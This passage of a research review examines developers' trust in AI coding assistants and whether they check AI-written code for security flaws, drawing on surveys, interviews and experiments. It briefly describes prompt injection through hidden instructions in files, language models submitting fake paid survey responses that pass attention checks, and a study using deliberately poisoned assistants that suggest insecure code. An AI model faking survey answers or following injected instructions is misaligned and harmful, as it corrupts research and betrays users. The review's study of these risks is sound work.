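The largest change was in how well students felt they understood Copilot, which rose by a full point right after a lecture explaining it. Overall trust rose by less than 0.2 across the whole study, and neither of the two changes along the way was statistically significant. The item closest to overreliance, about believing output without being certain of it, hardly changed. A single average of all six items would have suggested that trust was growing, when most of the increase was in something other than trust.

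Shah and colleagues also asked students whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% said it had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% said it had risen and 36.6% said it had fallen. So more than a third reported a drop in trust over a period when the average of every item rose slightly. Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, and people are poor at remembering how they felt ten days earlier. The researchers saw the discrepancy only because they asked both kinds of question.

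The study had no comparison group that went without the lecture or did the project without Copilot, so the changes in trust may be partly due to the instructor's enthusiasm or to answering the same questions three times, and not only to experience. The study also did not measure how closely the students checked Copilot's code.

### Interviews and think-aloud sessions

A *semi-structured interview* covers a list of topics, but unlike a questionnaire, it lets the researcher change their order and follow up on unexpected answers. If a developer says she trusts the assistant, the interviewer can ask what she trusts it for, and may learn that her trust is really in the review process. Interviews are good for discovering reasons and distinctions that nobody had thought to put in a survey. They cannot show how common those are, and a developer's account of how she reviews code is still self-report.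 For example, the PICSE interviews produced plausible ideas about trust, but when Choudhuri and colleagues put those ideas to 238 developers, the answers did not group as expected.

Researchers often study interview transcripts and written answers by *thematic analysis*, in which they label passages with short codes, group the codes into themes and revise both as they read on. Shah and colleagues had two researchers independently label a third of the students' written answers, discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus, revise the themes and go on to the next third. Such discussion catches careless readings, but two people from the same research group may overlook the same things.

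The themes helped explain why some students' trust rose and others' fell. After the project, 57% of those whose trust had risen mentioned correct code from Copilot, and 54% of those whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. Of all 71 students, 36.6% wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer. Other students may have believed the same things without mentioning them. Shah and colleagues do not list security among the most common themes, but the students may still have been concerned about it, because the researchers had asked only why their trust changed.

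A survey with open questions has some of the benefits of both questionnaires and interviews. In *What Needs Attention?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) used developers' written answers about challenges and risks to explain why the developers had rated some features of the tools poorly.

Interviewers commonly stop at *saturation*, the point at which further interviews add no new themes. Whether they have missed any views by then depends partly on how many people they interviewed and how they recruited them. If one developer in ten holds a particular view, there is a 21% chance that fifteen randomly chosen interviewees will include nobody who holds it. With thirty, the chance falls to 4%. If all the interviewees come from one company, researchers may reach saturation without hearing views found only elsewhere.

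In a *think-aloud session*, a person says what they are thinking while doing a task. A researcher can watch a developer open the diff for the profile endpoint and hear whether she wonders who is allowed to change which record. This measures scrutiny much more directly than asking her about it a month later. But talking slows people down, and being watched probably makes them more careful. They also tend not to mention what they do by habit, which may include approving a change.

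Think-aloud sessions are also useful for testing surveys. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested agents on 150 vulnerabilities.) Before the survey went out, three people worked through a draft while thinking aloud. They struggled with a question that offered five roles a person can take towards an agent, such as "consultant" or "approver", so the researchers replaced it with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Otherwise, some of the variation in the answers would have come from people guessing what the roles meant.

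### What distorts the answers

Developers know they are supposed to check code, and many will want to look careful, so they may overstate how closely they check. Anonymity helps reduce this problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues did not ask for names, and they stored the email addresses people gave for payment separately from their answers. They also asked respondents to think about the past month, since people remember a recent month better than their general habits. A majority admitted to often approving some kinds of agent action without close review, and the true share is higher if others hid this to look careful.

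Earlier questions also influence later answers. A developer who has just rated her fear of leaked passwords may then remember her code reviews as more thorough than they were. Wu, Wermke and colleagues put the section on reviewing code before the one on managing risk, which guards against this, although they let respondents go back to earlier pages. Choudhuri and colleagues randomised the order of questions within each block. Randomising spreads these effects evenly so that they don't favour one result, but it doesn't remove them.

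Survey and interview results also depend on who answers. Shah and colleagues' participants were students, and of the 60 who gave their background, 57% had never done an internship. Their trust may change faster than that of a developer with ten years of habits, and their code editor was not a target for attackers. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, about a third of respondents answered as freelance or independent developers. Freelancers often have no colleague to review their pull requests, so "I review most of the code carefully" may describe the only check on a freelancer's code but the first of several on a team. Researchers can report the groups separately if each has enough people.

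Sponsorship can bias a survey even when the statistics are sound. GitHub and Microsoft, which sell Copilot, ran the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues with their own internal tools and distributed it through team leads. Two of the researchers worked at GitHub. This gave the researchers access to working developers whom academics rarely reach, but it also meant that employees were rating a kind of product their employer sells, at their boss's request. They may have given higher ratings than developers elsewhere would, so the average level of trust is less dependable than the structure of the scale.

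### Survey answers written by AI

Language models can now fill in a survey convincingly and pass *attention checks*, which are questions with an obvious required answer. People have an incentive to submit fake responses to any survey that pays participants and is open to anyone with the link. Wu, Wermke and colleagues recruited participants in August and September 2026 and offered six dollars for a valid response. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions they received. Of the 583, 492 came through LinkedIn and similar channels and 91 through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants.

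The first screening step used simple rules to remove 122 responses. Thirty-eight were incomplete, 27 failed an attention check and 43 were duplicates. Five came from respondents who said, when asked, that they were a bot or a language model. The remaining nine had other faults.

The researchers then screened responses for speed. The survey was supposed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Completion times for the 379 remaining responses from the open channels formed a fast cluster and a slower one. The researchers fitted a statistical curve to each cluster and found that a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. They excluded all responses from these channels that took under 13 minutes, which removed 251 and left 210 across all channels. Every Prolific response had taken longer than 12 minutes, and none were removed at this step.

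They then looked for suspicious patterns in the 210, such as identical ratings down a whole page or near-identical written answers from different people, and flagged 33. GPT-5.6 read all the responses twice, under two sets of instructions, and flagged five more. The researchers reviewed these 38 themselves and removed seven. One of the seven had identical ratings on five pages and a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

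After exclusions, 25% of the submissions from the open channels remained, against 87% from Prolific. The gap is strong evidence that many of the open-channel submissions were worthless, but it doesn't show how many came from AI. About two thirds of all exclusions were for speed. A speed check would catch a bored person clicking through but miss an AI agent told to wait, and it probably also removed some honest, fast readers. The team repeated its main analyses for each channel separately and got results in the same direction, which is reassuring about the findings but doesn't show that all 203 remaining responses were genuine.

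Any fake respondents who remain in the sample distort the results in different ways, depending on how they answer. Random answers weaken correlations, which could hide a real link between trust and checking. An AI that poses as an enthusiastic developer and agrees with everything creates correlations that don't exist among real developers. Recruiting through open channels with a cash reward is therefore a poor way to study this question unless researchers can verify that respondents are real developers.

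### A study that would connect trust with checking

Most of these problems shrink if researchers measure trust with a scale and then watch the same people work. Suppose a university recruits 200 professional developers through several employers that don't sell AI tools, and confirms each person's identity in a short video call. A week before the researchers watch them work, the developers complete the Jian items about the coding tool they will see, and a short scale that measures how ready they are to trust machines. The researchers score the Jian items separately for trust and distrust. They mix both sets of questions with others about productivity and job satisfaction so that security doesn't stand out.

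In the session, each developer reviews six pull requests that the tool has written for the online shop and approves them or asks for changes, as at work. Three are sound. One contains the profile endpoint without its ID check, one stores passwords with MD5, and one has an ordinary bug that the tests miss. The ordinary bug is there to distinguish developers who overlook security from those who read everything quickly. The software records which files they open and what tests they run. To count as having found a flaw, a developer must describe it, because someone could reject the endpoint's pull request over a variable name. The sound pull requests show whether a developer can tell good code from bad or just rejects a lot.

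The developers do not think aloud during the reviews. Afterwards, the researchers replay the recordings with twenty of them and ask what they were looking for at each point. All 200 developers then review a similar endpoint with an instruction to look for access-control flaws. Developers who missed the first flaw but find this one knew enough to find the first and had not looked for it. If they miss both, they may lack the skill, and their trust in the tool would then explain little about why they missed the flaws.

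Two hundred people would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If 60% of the more trusting half and 40% of the less trusting half approved the flawed endpoint, about 95 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

That would still be a correlation, and more trusting developers might just be less experienced. To test whether trust is the cause, the researchers could add a practice task in which a random half of the developers see the tool make obvious mistakes unrelated to security, and measure trust before and after the task with the three-item scale. If trust falls in that half, and those developers then find the missing ID check more often than the others, lower trust is a likely reason, though the mistakes might also have made them more alert regardless of trust.

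## What developers say about trust and security risk

The most quoted figures on developers' trust in AI come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 80% of developers were using AI tools in 2025, but the share who trusted the accuracy of the output had dropped from 40% to 29%. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the most popular tools. The survey ran from 29 May to 23 June 2025 and received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

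Accounts of the survey differ slightly on the numbers but agree on the direction. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* puts trust at 43% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Shein (2025) reported in *Stack Overflow*, a TechRepublic article, that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow cautions in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed some answers. That can't account for the rise in distrust, because the figures from The Decoder and Shein imply that the share of respondents who neither trusted nor distrusted the tools fell from 26% in 2024 to 21% in 2025.

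Use grew over the same period, from 44% of respondents in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so many developers were evidently relying on tools they didn't trust much. The most common frustration, named by 45%, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. These answers reflect errors that developers noticed, so they would not capture flaws like the one in the shop's profile endpoint.

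### How a new question turned 31% into 87%

Stack Overflow changed its trust question for the 2026 survey, which ran for seven weeks and drew 30,903 responses. It asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and 14,304 of them chose one of these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
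| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 2025 question asked about accuracy and did not offer the conditions attached to the 2026 answers. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and therefore reads every line, would have said in 2025 that she distrusts its accuracy. In 2026 she could choose the first of the four answers and join the 87% without having changed her mind. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from a company that trains programmers, gives a much gloomier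 reading of the same table, highlighting the 6.6% who trust AI even with important decisions.

These two questions don't show whether trust rose or fell between 2025 and 2026. Stack Overflow's question about attitudes to AI is a better guide because its answers are easier to compare. The share of respondents with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and was 62% in 2026. The share with an unfavourable view rose only slightly, from 20% in 2025 to 21.5% in 2026. If trust had nearly tripled, attitudes would probably have improved more.

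AI use did keep growing. Ardan Labs puts it at 83% in 2026, although Stack Overflow had reworded that question too, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. Use of agents grew faster, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. People still kept AI away from some work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well, and 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

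Our World in Data also points out that respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and emails. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead are less likely to see the invitation, so the sample may be more sceptical of AI than developers in general. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results, because it licenses its answers to AI companies as "verified" knowledge, which is worth more if developers doubt what the models produce.

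Neither trust question mentions security, which is a more serious limitation. The 48% who trust output they can "easily verify" may mean only that they can see whether it works.

### Code that looks correct but isn't

Sonar asked 1,149 people more directly about checking in October 2025, for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Most were software engineers, and all had used AI at work in the past year. About three quarters used GitHub Copilot, and about as many used ChatGPT. Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, and the report ends with a chapter recommending it for AI-written code. Sonar therefore benefits if readers conclude that developers don't trust AI code and don't check it enough.

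Its three best-known results come from statements that respondents rated from "completely disagree" to "completely agree":

- 96% did not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct.
- 61% agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable".
- 48% always checked their AI-assisted code before committing it, that is, saving it to the project's history.

Sonar did not count agreement the same way for each figure. The 61% includes developers who only somewhat agreed. For trust, Sonar counted only complete agreement, so a developer who somewhat agreed that AI code is correct is among the 96%. Counting those developers as trusting would lower that figure, but about two thirds or more of the sample would still not have expressed trust. The 48% also includes only complete agreement, so a developer who checks nearly everything and answered "somewhat agree" is in the other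 52%.

Even so, if 96% did not fully trust the code and 52% did not fully agree that they always check it, at least 48% of the sample must have had some doubt about the code without firmly claiming to always check it. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the real share may be larger. The statement also does not define "check", so someone who runs the program once before committing could agree completely.

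In Sonar's survey, 38% of respondents said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said that it takes less.

### The first detailed interviews about security

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann et al., 2024) gave the first detailed account of how software professionals think about security when they use AI. It draws on interviews with 27 people, most of whom used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and on 68 Reddit posts and 122 comments. The interviews took place between July 2023 and March 2024 and lasted 55 minutes on average.

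Most interviewees mistrusted the security of AI suggestions, usually because they had seen the tools make ordinary mistakes and inferred that the security was probably no better. One participant said that he could not trust the code to be correct, so he wasn't sure he should trust its security either. Few had run into actual security problems. One who had, a security expert, said that the assistant didn't hash or salt passwords unless told to.

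Interviewees described checking AI code in up to three steps. Almost all read it first, many then ran it and fixed what didn't work, and about half mentioned review by colleagues before merging. When reading the code, most looked for functional errors. Only some looked specifically for security problems, and one said he didn't check security at all. Another said he generated only a few lines at a time and that such small functions "don't have security concerns at all", but the profile endpoint's flaw would fit into a few lines.

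These accounts probably describe better-than-average practice. All the interviewees dealt with security at least sometimes, and eight were security experts. They averaged 55 points on a questionnaire about confidence in secure development, on which freelancers in an earlier study had averaged 24. Klemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated how much they check. On Reddit, where nobody was asking about security, two of the 68 posts and none of the comments were specifically about it.

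Later surveys also found the mistrust that Klemmer and colleagues reported. Sonar's respondents had similar doubts about correctness two years later, with newer tools. The claim that almost everyone reads the code has weaker support, because only 48% of Sonar's much larger sample fully agreed that they always check it.

### Whether AI makes developers feel better at security

In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) surveyed 105 people about security between May and July 2024. A quarter felt confident in the security of AI-generated code compared with their own, 43% did not, and the rest were neutral. Of the respondents, 89% used ChatGPT and 59% used Copilot. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through conferences and their own contacts. They included students and hobbyists, so about half the sample were not professional programmers.

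Participants also rated their proficiency in writing secure code as beginner, intermediate or advanced, once without AI tools and once with them. This table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of people.

| Experience | People | Advanced without AI | Advanced with AI | Beginner without AI | Beginner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or learning | 17 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
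| Up to 2 years | 26 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 to 5 years | 29 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 to 8 years | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 years | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| More than 11 years | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Some novices felt that AI made them better at secure coding, while many of the most experienced developers felt that it made them worse. Of the ten people with more than 11 years' experience, seven rated themselves advanced when working without AI, but only one did when working with it. Overall, 20% thought their proficiency rose with AI, 24% thought it fell, and 56% saw no change.

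Kudriavtseva and colleagues report that the correlation between experience and proficiency was 0.94 without AI and −0.03 with it. Those values appear to be correlations across the six experience groups, which hide the variation within each group. Across the 105 individuals, the table implies correlations of about 0.6 and 0.1. That is still a large drop, but the changes at either end of the table involve only a few people.

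The researchers suggest that this may be a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it. Experienced developers may know more about the flaws in AI code and so rate themselves lower. But both groups could be rating themselves accurately. A student who has never heard of salting may get a better password function from ChatGPT than she would write herself, while an expert may get a worse one. Nobody tested the participants' code. The question is also ambiguous, because "proficiency with AI" could mean the security of the finished code or skill at spotting the tool's mistakes. A novice could produce more secure code with AI and still be unable to spot its mistakes.

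Their answers about checking also depended on the form of the question. When given a list of recommended practices, 82% chose thorough review of all AI code before integrating it. When asked in an open question which practices they currently followed, 12 people mentioned thorough review and six mentioned scanning tools. Many skipped that question or answered briefly, so 12 is not a count of everyone who reviews code, but selecting a good practice from a list is much easier than describing one's own.

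### The risks developers name and the ones they overlook

Developers bring up leaked company data more readily than any other security risk. It was the main workplace concern in the interviews by Klemmer and colleagues. Participants feared that a provider might suffer a breach or train future models on what they typed, and many avoided giving the assistant any of their own code. It was also the top concern in Sonar's survey, where 57% were very or extremely concerned about exposing sensitive company or customer data. Yet 52% of the ChatGPT users surveyed used it through personal accounts, which their employers have little means of monitoring. Sonar does not report whether the respondents who were worried about exposing data were the ones using personal accounts.

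Nearly as many developers worry about insecure code. Sonar found that 47% were very or extremely concerned about new or subtle vulnerabilities and 44% about severe ones. In the Leiden survey, 59% said AI was likely to repeat similar vulnerabilities across the code it generates, and 52% selected the risk that it would introduce new ones. These figures are higher partly because participants had agreed to answer questions about security and picked the risks from a list.

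Even more of the Leiden participants, 65%, chose overreliance on AI without human oversight. Many of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees likewise feared that software professionals would trust AI blindly, though they generally described their own checking as careful. Developers therefore know that checking too little is dangerous, but some may think it is mainly other people who do it.

Invented packages get much less attention. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads and uses, and language models sometimes recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and a developer who follows the model's advice will then install it. Klemmer and colleagues raise this danger themselves to explain why even a short snippet can be harmful. A few of the Leiden participants wrote in related worries about outdated or conflicting libraries. None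 of the 14 concerns that Sonar compares by company size is about packages, so its respondents had little chance to name this risk. When a survey uses a fixed list, readers can't tell whether developers forgot a risk or the researchers left it out.

The same applies to agents with too much access, such as one that can read the shop's customer database when its task is to change a button. Klemmer and colleagues did their interviews before agents were common, and the Leiden list did not include this risk. Sonar's nearest item is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gets a model to follow hostile instructions, for instance by hiding them in a file it reads. Between a quarter and just over a third of respondents were very concerned about that, depending on company size, although 64% of the full sample said their teams had used or tried agents. But Sonar's question doesn't cover harm without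 an attacker, such as an agent with broad access deleting the wrong files. The survey of agent users by Wu, Wermke and colleagues is a better guide to this worry.

### Experience and workplace

Experienced developers express more distrust than beginners on some survey questions but fewer complaints on others. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI output, according to The Decoder, while 37% of students trusted it, slightly more than respondents overall. In the Leiden survey, 15% of those with at least six years' experience had no confidence at all in the security of AI code, compared with 5% of those with up to two years. But in Sonar's survey, 66% of developers with ten years' experience or less agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more. The more experienced group was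 also less likely to say that AI code takes more effort to review than human code (29%, against 40%).

These results are compatible, because Sonar's statements are partly about trouble the tool has already caused. Veterans may expect less of AI and also have less trouble with it, because they give it more suitable tasks or fix its mistakes quickly. Sonar offers a similar explanation. Some veterans may also be overconfident and miss flaws, which self-reports can't rule out.

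The risks developers worry about vary with company size. In Sonar's survey, developers at companies with more than 1,000 employees were more concerned than those at companies with fewer than 200 about data exposure (61% against 54%) and compliance with coding standards (38% against 28%). The two groups were almost equally concerned about severe vulnerabilities (45% and 46%). Large companies have legal departments and customer contracts that remind developers about data and compliance, but an insecure endpoint is as easy to overlook there as at a small company.

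Sixty-seven percent of developers at the smaller companies said AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 56% at large companies, and 28% named correcting or rewriting it as a major source of tedious work, compared with 17%. Separate rules or automated checks for AI code were rare everywhere, and rarer at the smaller companies (12% against 18%). Across the whole sample, 37% said AI had made their organisation more rigorous about code security, and roughly another third said their organisation was still working out what to change.

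Differences between countries can be larger than either of these. Among the ten countries with the most participants in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, trust was highest in India, at 56%, while Italy was at 31%. High stakes don't necessarily bring more distrust. Solidity is a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain and often control money directly. In its 2025 developer survey, 45% of the 1,095 respondents expressed distrust of AI output, about the same as the 46% in Stack Overflow's general survey that year.

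## What developers do about security while coding with AI

Most developers say they don't fully trust AI-written code. To find out whether they act on that, researchers have to watch them work or examine the code they produce. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared what developers said with what they did. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; the other developer had no time for the coding task.

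### Fourteen developers and a profile endpoint

In the interviews, most developers rated their trust in AI output between 4 and 7 out of 10. One described the tool as a junior colleague whom he trusted, "but not 100%". Another said her biggest concern was code that looks correct but is insecure. Several had caught vulnerabilities in earlier suggestions.

The developers then chose from three tasks: writing an endpoint that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, or repairing an upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong person's folder. None of the task descriptions included security requirements. The endpoint was nearly identical to the online shop's, and Gemini wrote it with the same flaw for one developer. She immediately saw that any user could change any profile and told Gemini to add a check.

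Only one other developer found a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. After repairing the upload function, he asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included attacks that overload a server with requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. The other 12 either didn't review their code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities. One of the six people who worked on the endpoint pointed out the missing check, although Gemini may have written a safer version for some of the others.

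The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt. Most passages say none did, but one says 12 did not, which implies that two did. Those two may be the developers who found problems, since both brought up security later, but that is a guess. Either way, at least 12 developers asked for working code without asking for it to be secure, even though they had just spent about half an hour discussing security.

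Being interviewed and observed probably made the developers more careful than usual. But they were probably also less careful because they were unpaid volunteers, had perhaps 10 to 25 minutes left for coding because of the interview, and were writing code that no customer would use. One participant was happy with his code but said he wouldn't be in his actual job. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what developers ask for by default than of what they would accept in a product.

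Bappy and colleagues also report that experience did not predict who noticed problems. But only two participants noticed any, and no participant had more than five years' experience, so the study had little chance of finding a link. One developer's choice is more informative about how people decide when to be careful. He chose the project set-up because he would use AI for that "without any thought", but the researchers had included it to see whether anyone would think about safe default settings and how to handle secret keys.

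### When researchers ask for security

Perhaps these developers ignored security because nobody had asked for it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), the researchers told 44 freelance developers, each with at least a year of Java experience, that their code would be judged on both correctness and security. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets an application read someone's Google data without knowing their password.

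Copilot helped people get the code to work. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without.

None of the solutions was fully secure. On the connection task, 18 of 22 people with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one. Nobody in either group made the program check that the certificate, which proves a server's identity, named the intended server. As with the profile endpoint, the code worked despite the missing check, but an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the traffic.

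The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on security, and the small differences favoured Copilot, but a study can't show much about which group was better when everyone fails. Copilot also doubled the number of working OAuth programs, all of them insecure. A company would not release a program that doesn't run, so an assistant can increase the number of vulnerabilities that reach customers even if it leaves the share of insecure programs unchanged.

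Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot. Five of them had copied the wording from the task description, and the other two raised it deliberately. One of these two asked for a security review of a working OAuth program and received advice about storing credentials safely, but didn't change the code. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained all three flaws that the researchers found in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the certificate flaw after the developer asked it to double-check.

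The researchers then tested what a general request would have achieved by adding one sentence to the end of each of the 38 chats still available. The sentence asked Copilot to review the code and improve it based on security best practices. On the connection task, this fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol and the single case of accepting any certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases, and in 45% of the remaining cases Copilot gave relevant advice without changing the code.

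The same sentence helped much less with the OAuth programs. Copilot warned about unprotected secrets but offered no adequate fix, and it didn't mention three other flaws, including missing protection against forged requests and intercepted authorisation codes. A developer who received this list of improvements might reasonably conclude that the rest of the program was sound. Mousavi and colleagues also don't report whether the revised programs still ran. This matters because Al Mamun and Uddin found that a model given security guidance often added checks that rejected legitimate input. Even so, almost nobody wrote the sentence, though it would have removed several of the flaws.

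### Where the claim of less secure code and more confidence comes from

The idea that AI assistants lead people to write less secure code while feeling more confident about it comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and had 14 others work without one. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. All could search the web, and the researchers described the tasks as "security-related". The table shows the share of secure answers.

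| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

On the folder task, Codex often wrote code that checked whether a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder, "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../private" passes that check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. One participant asked Codex to limit access to that folder, received this check and submitted it. On the signing task, another participant received code that lacked an import, added the import, tested that the signature worked and submitted an insecure answer. Both had checked only whether the code worked.

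The evidence is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The comparison group was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points of its results. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security classes, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

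The paper also reports its database results inconsistently. The task tested for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that the database then runs as part of a command. In the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote vulnerable code, but in the results table the second figure is 21%. The difference is statistically significant if 7% is right, but could easily be chance if 21% is. Perry and colleagues therefore give some reason to think that Codex made these mostly inexperienced programmers' code less secure, but not a firm estimate of how much.

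### Studies that found no clear harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with a smaller Codex model and reached a different conclusion. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, where memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed.

Failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are alike, so the researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line was more than 10% above the other group's. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% margin is common in medical trials, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing it is a judgement.

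The result also depends on how bugs are counted. On average, assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09). They also finished more functions, so their code that compiled contained more severe bugs in total, 451 compared with 290 for unassisted students.

Sandoval and colleagues traced the bugs in the assisted students' code to either the students or the model. The students had written 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, so the model's lines were about as buggy as their own. But the students often accepted the model's mistakes. Twenty-four of them made the same memory error when storing an item's name, and for 17 of these the error had first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing the error, accepted five, and had four copies of it in the finished file.

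In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) had 25 students and professionals solve two problems in C, with and without Copilot. There was no major difference in security on the easier problem, but on the harder one people with Copilot tended to score higher for security. The researchers suggest that people facing a hard problem concentrate on finding any solution, and that Copilot then gives them code at least as secure as what they would have written themselves. With so few participants, this is only a possible explanation, and the researchers leave testing it to later work.

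*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers assigned 159 freelance developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. The developers built part of a Python website where users register, log in and manage a list of links, and all of them were asked to pay attention to security. Each program earned one point for each of five flaws it avoided. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 overall).

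The averages hide a pattern in the individual flaws. The table shows the share of working programs that contained each one.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

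Gemini seems to have helped with passwords and SQL injection, which are well-known problems, but hardly at all with cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send the server a request the user never intended. Similarly, nineteen developers said they had taken measures against SQL injection, while four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting, in which text that one user enters runs as code in another user's browser. An assistant is least useful against flaws that its usual output doesn't address and the developer doesn't know about.

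Jost and colleagues found that more general programming experience was associated with better security, but they report two different sizes for the effect. In the text, the odds ratio is 1.43 for each standard deviation of experience (about five years), which would raise the chance of passing a security check from 30% to 38%. In their table, the odds ratio is 1.23, which would raise the chance from 30% to about 35%. A sentence in the text also gives the increase in the odds as 23%. Both odds ratios are statistically significant. The link is modest either way, since the simple correlation between experience and score was 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

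Developers who reported previous security experience did not show the same benefit. They averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none, a gap that could be due to chance. However, even a single course counted as experience.

### When the suggestion is insecure

These experiments let the assistants write whatever they normally would, so a secure program might mean the developer was careful or the tool wrote safe code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removed that ambiguity by using tools set up to suggest insecure code. The study observed 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten had a tool that wrote whole blocks of code from a description, ten had one that completed the line they were typing, and ten had no AI. All could use the internet.

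The table shows the share of developers whose code contained each flaw. For the two tools, the figure in brackets is the share who got the flaw by accepting a suggestion.

| Flaw | No AI | Line completion | Whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
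| Command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

These percentages measure how often people stopped an insecure suggestion, not how often ordinary AI code is insecure. People with the block-writing tool seldom stopped one. They typically typed a short request, skimmed the answer for its logic and tested whether it produced the right output. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. Bappy and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, in which developers frequently trusted suggestions to hash passwords with MD5.

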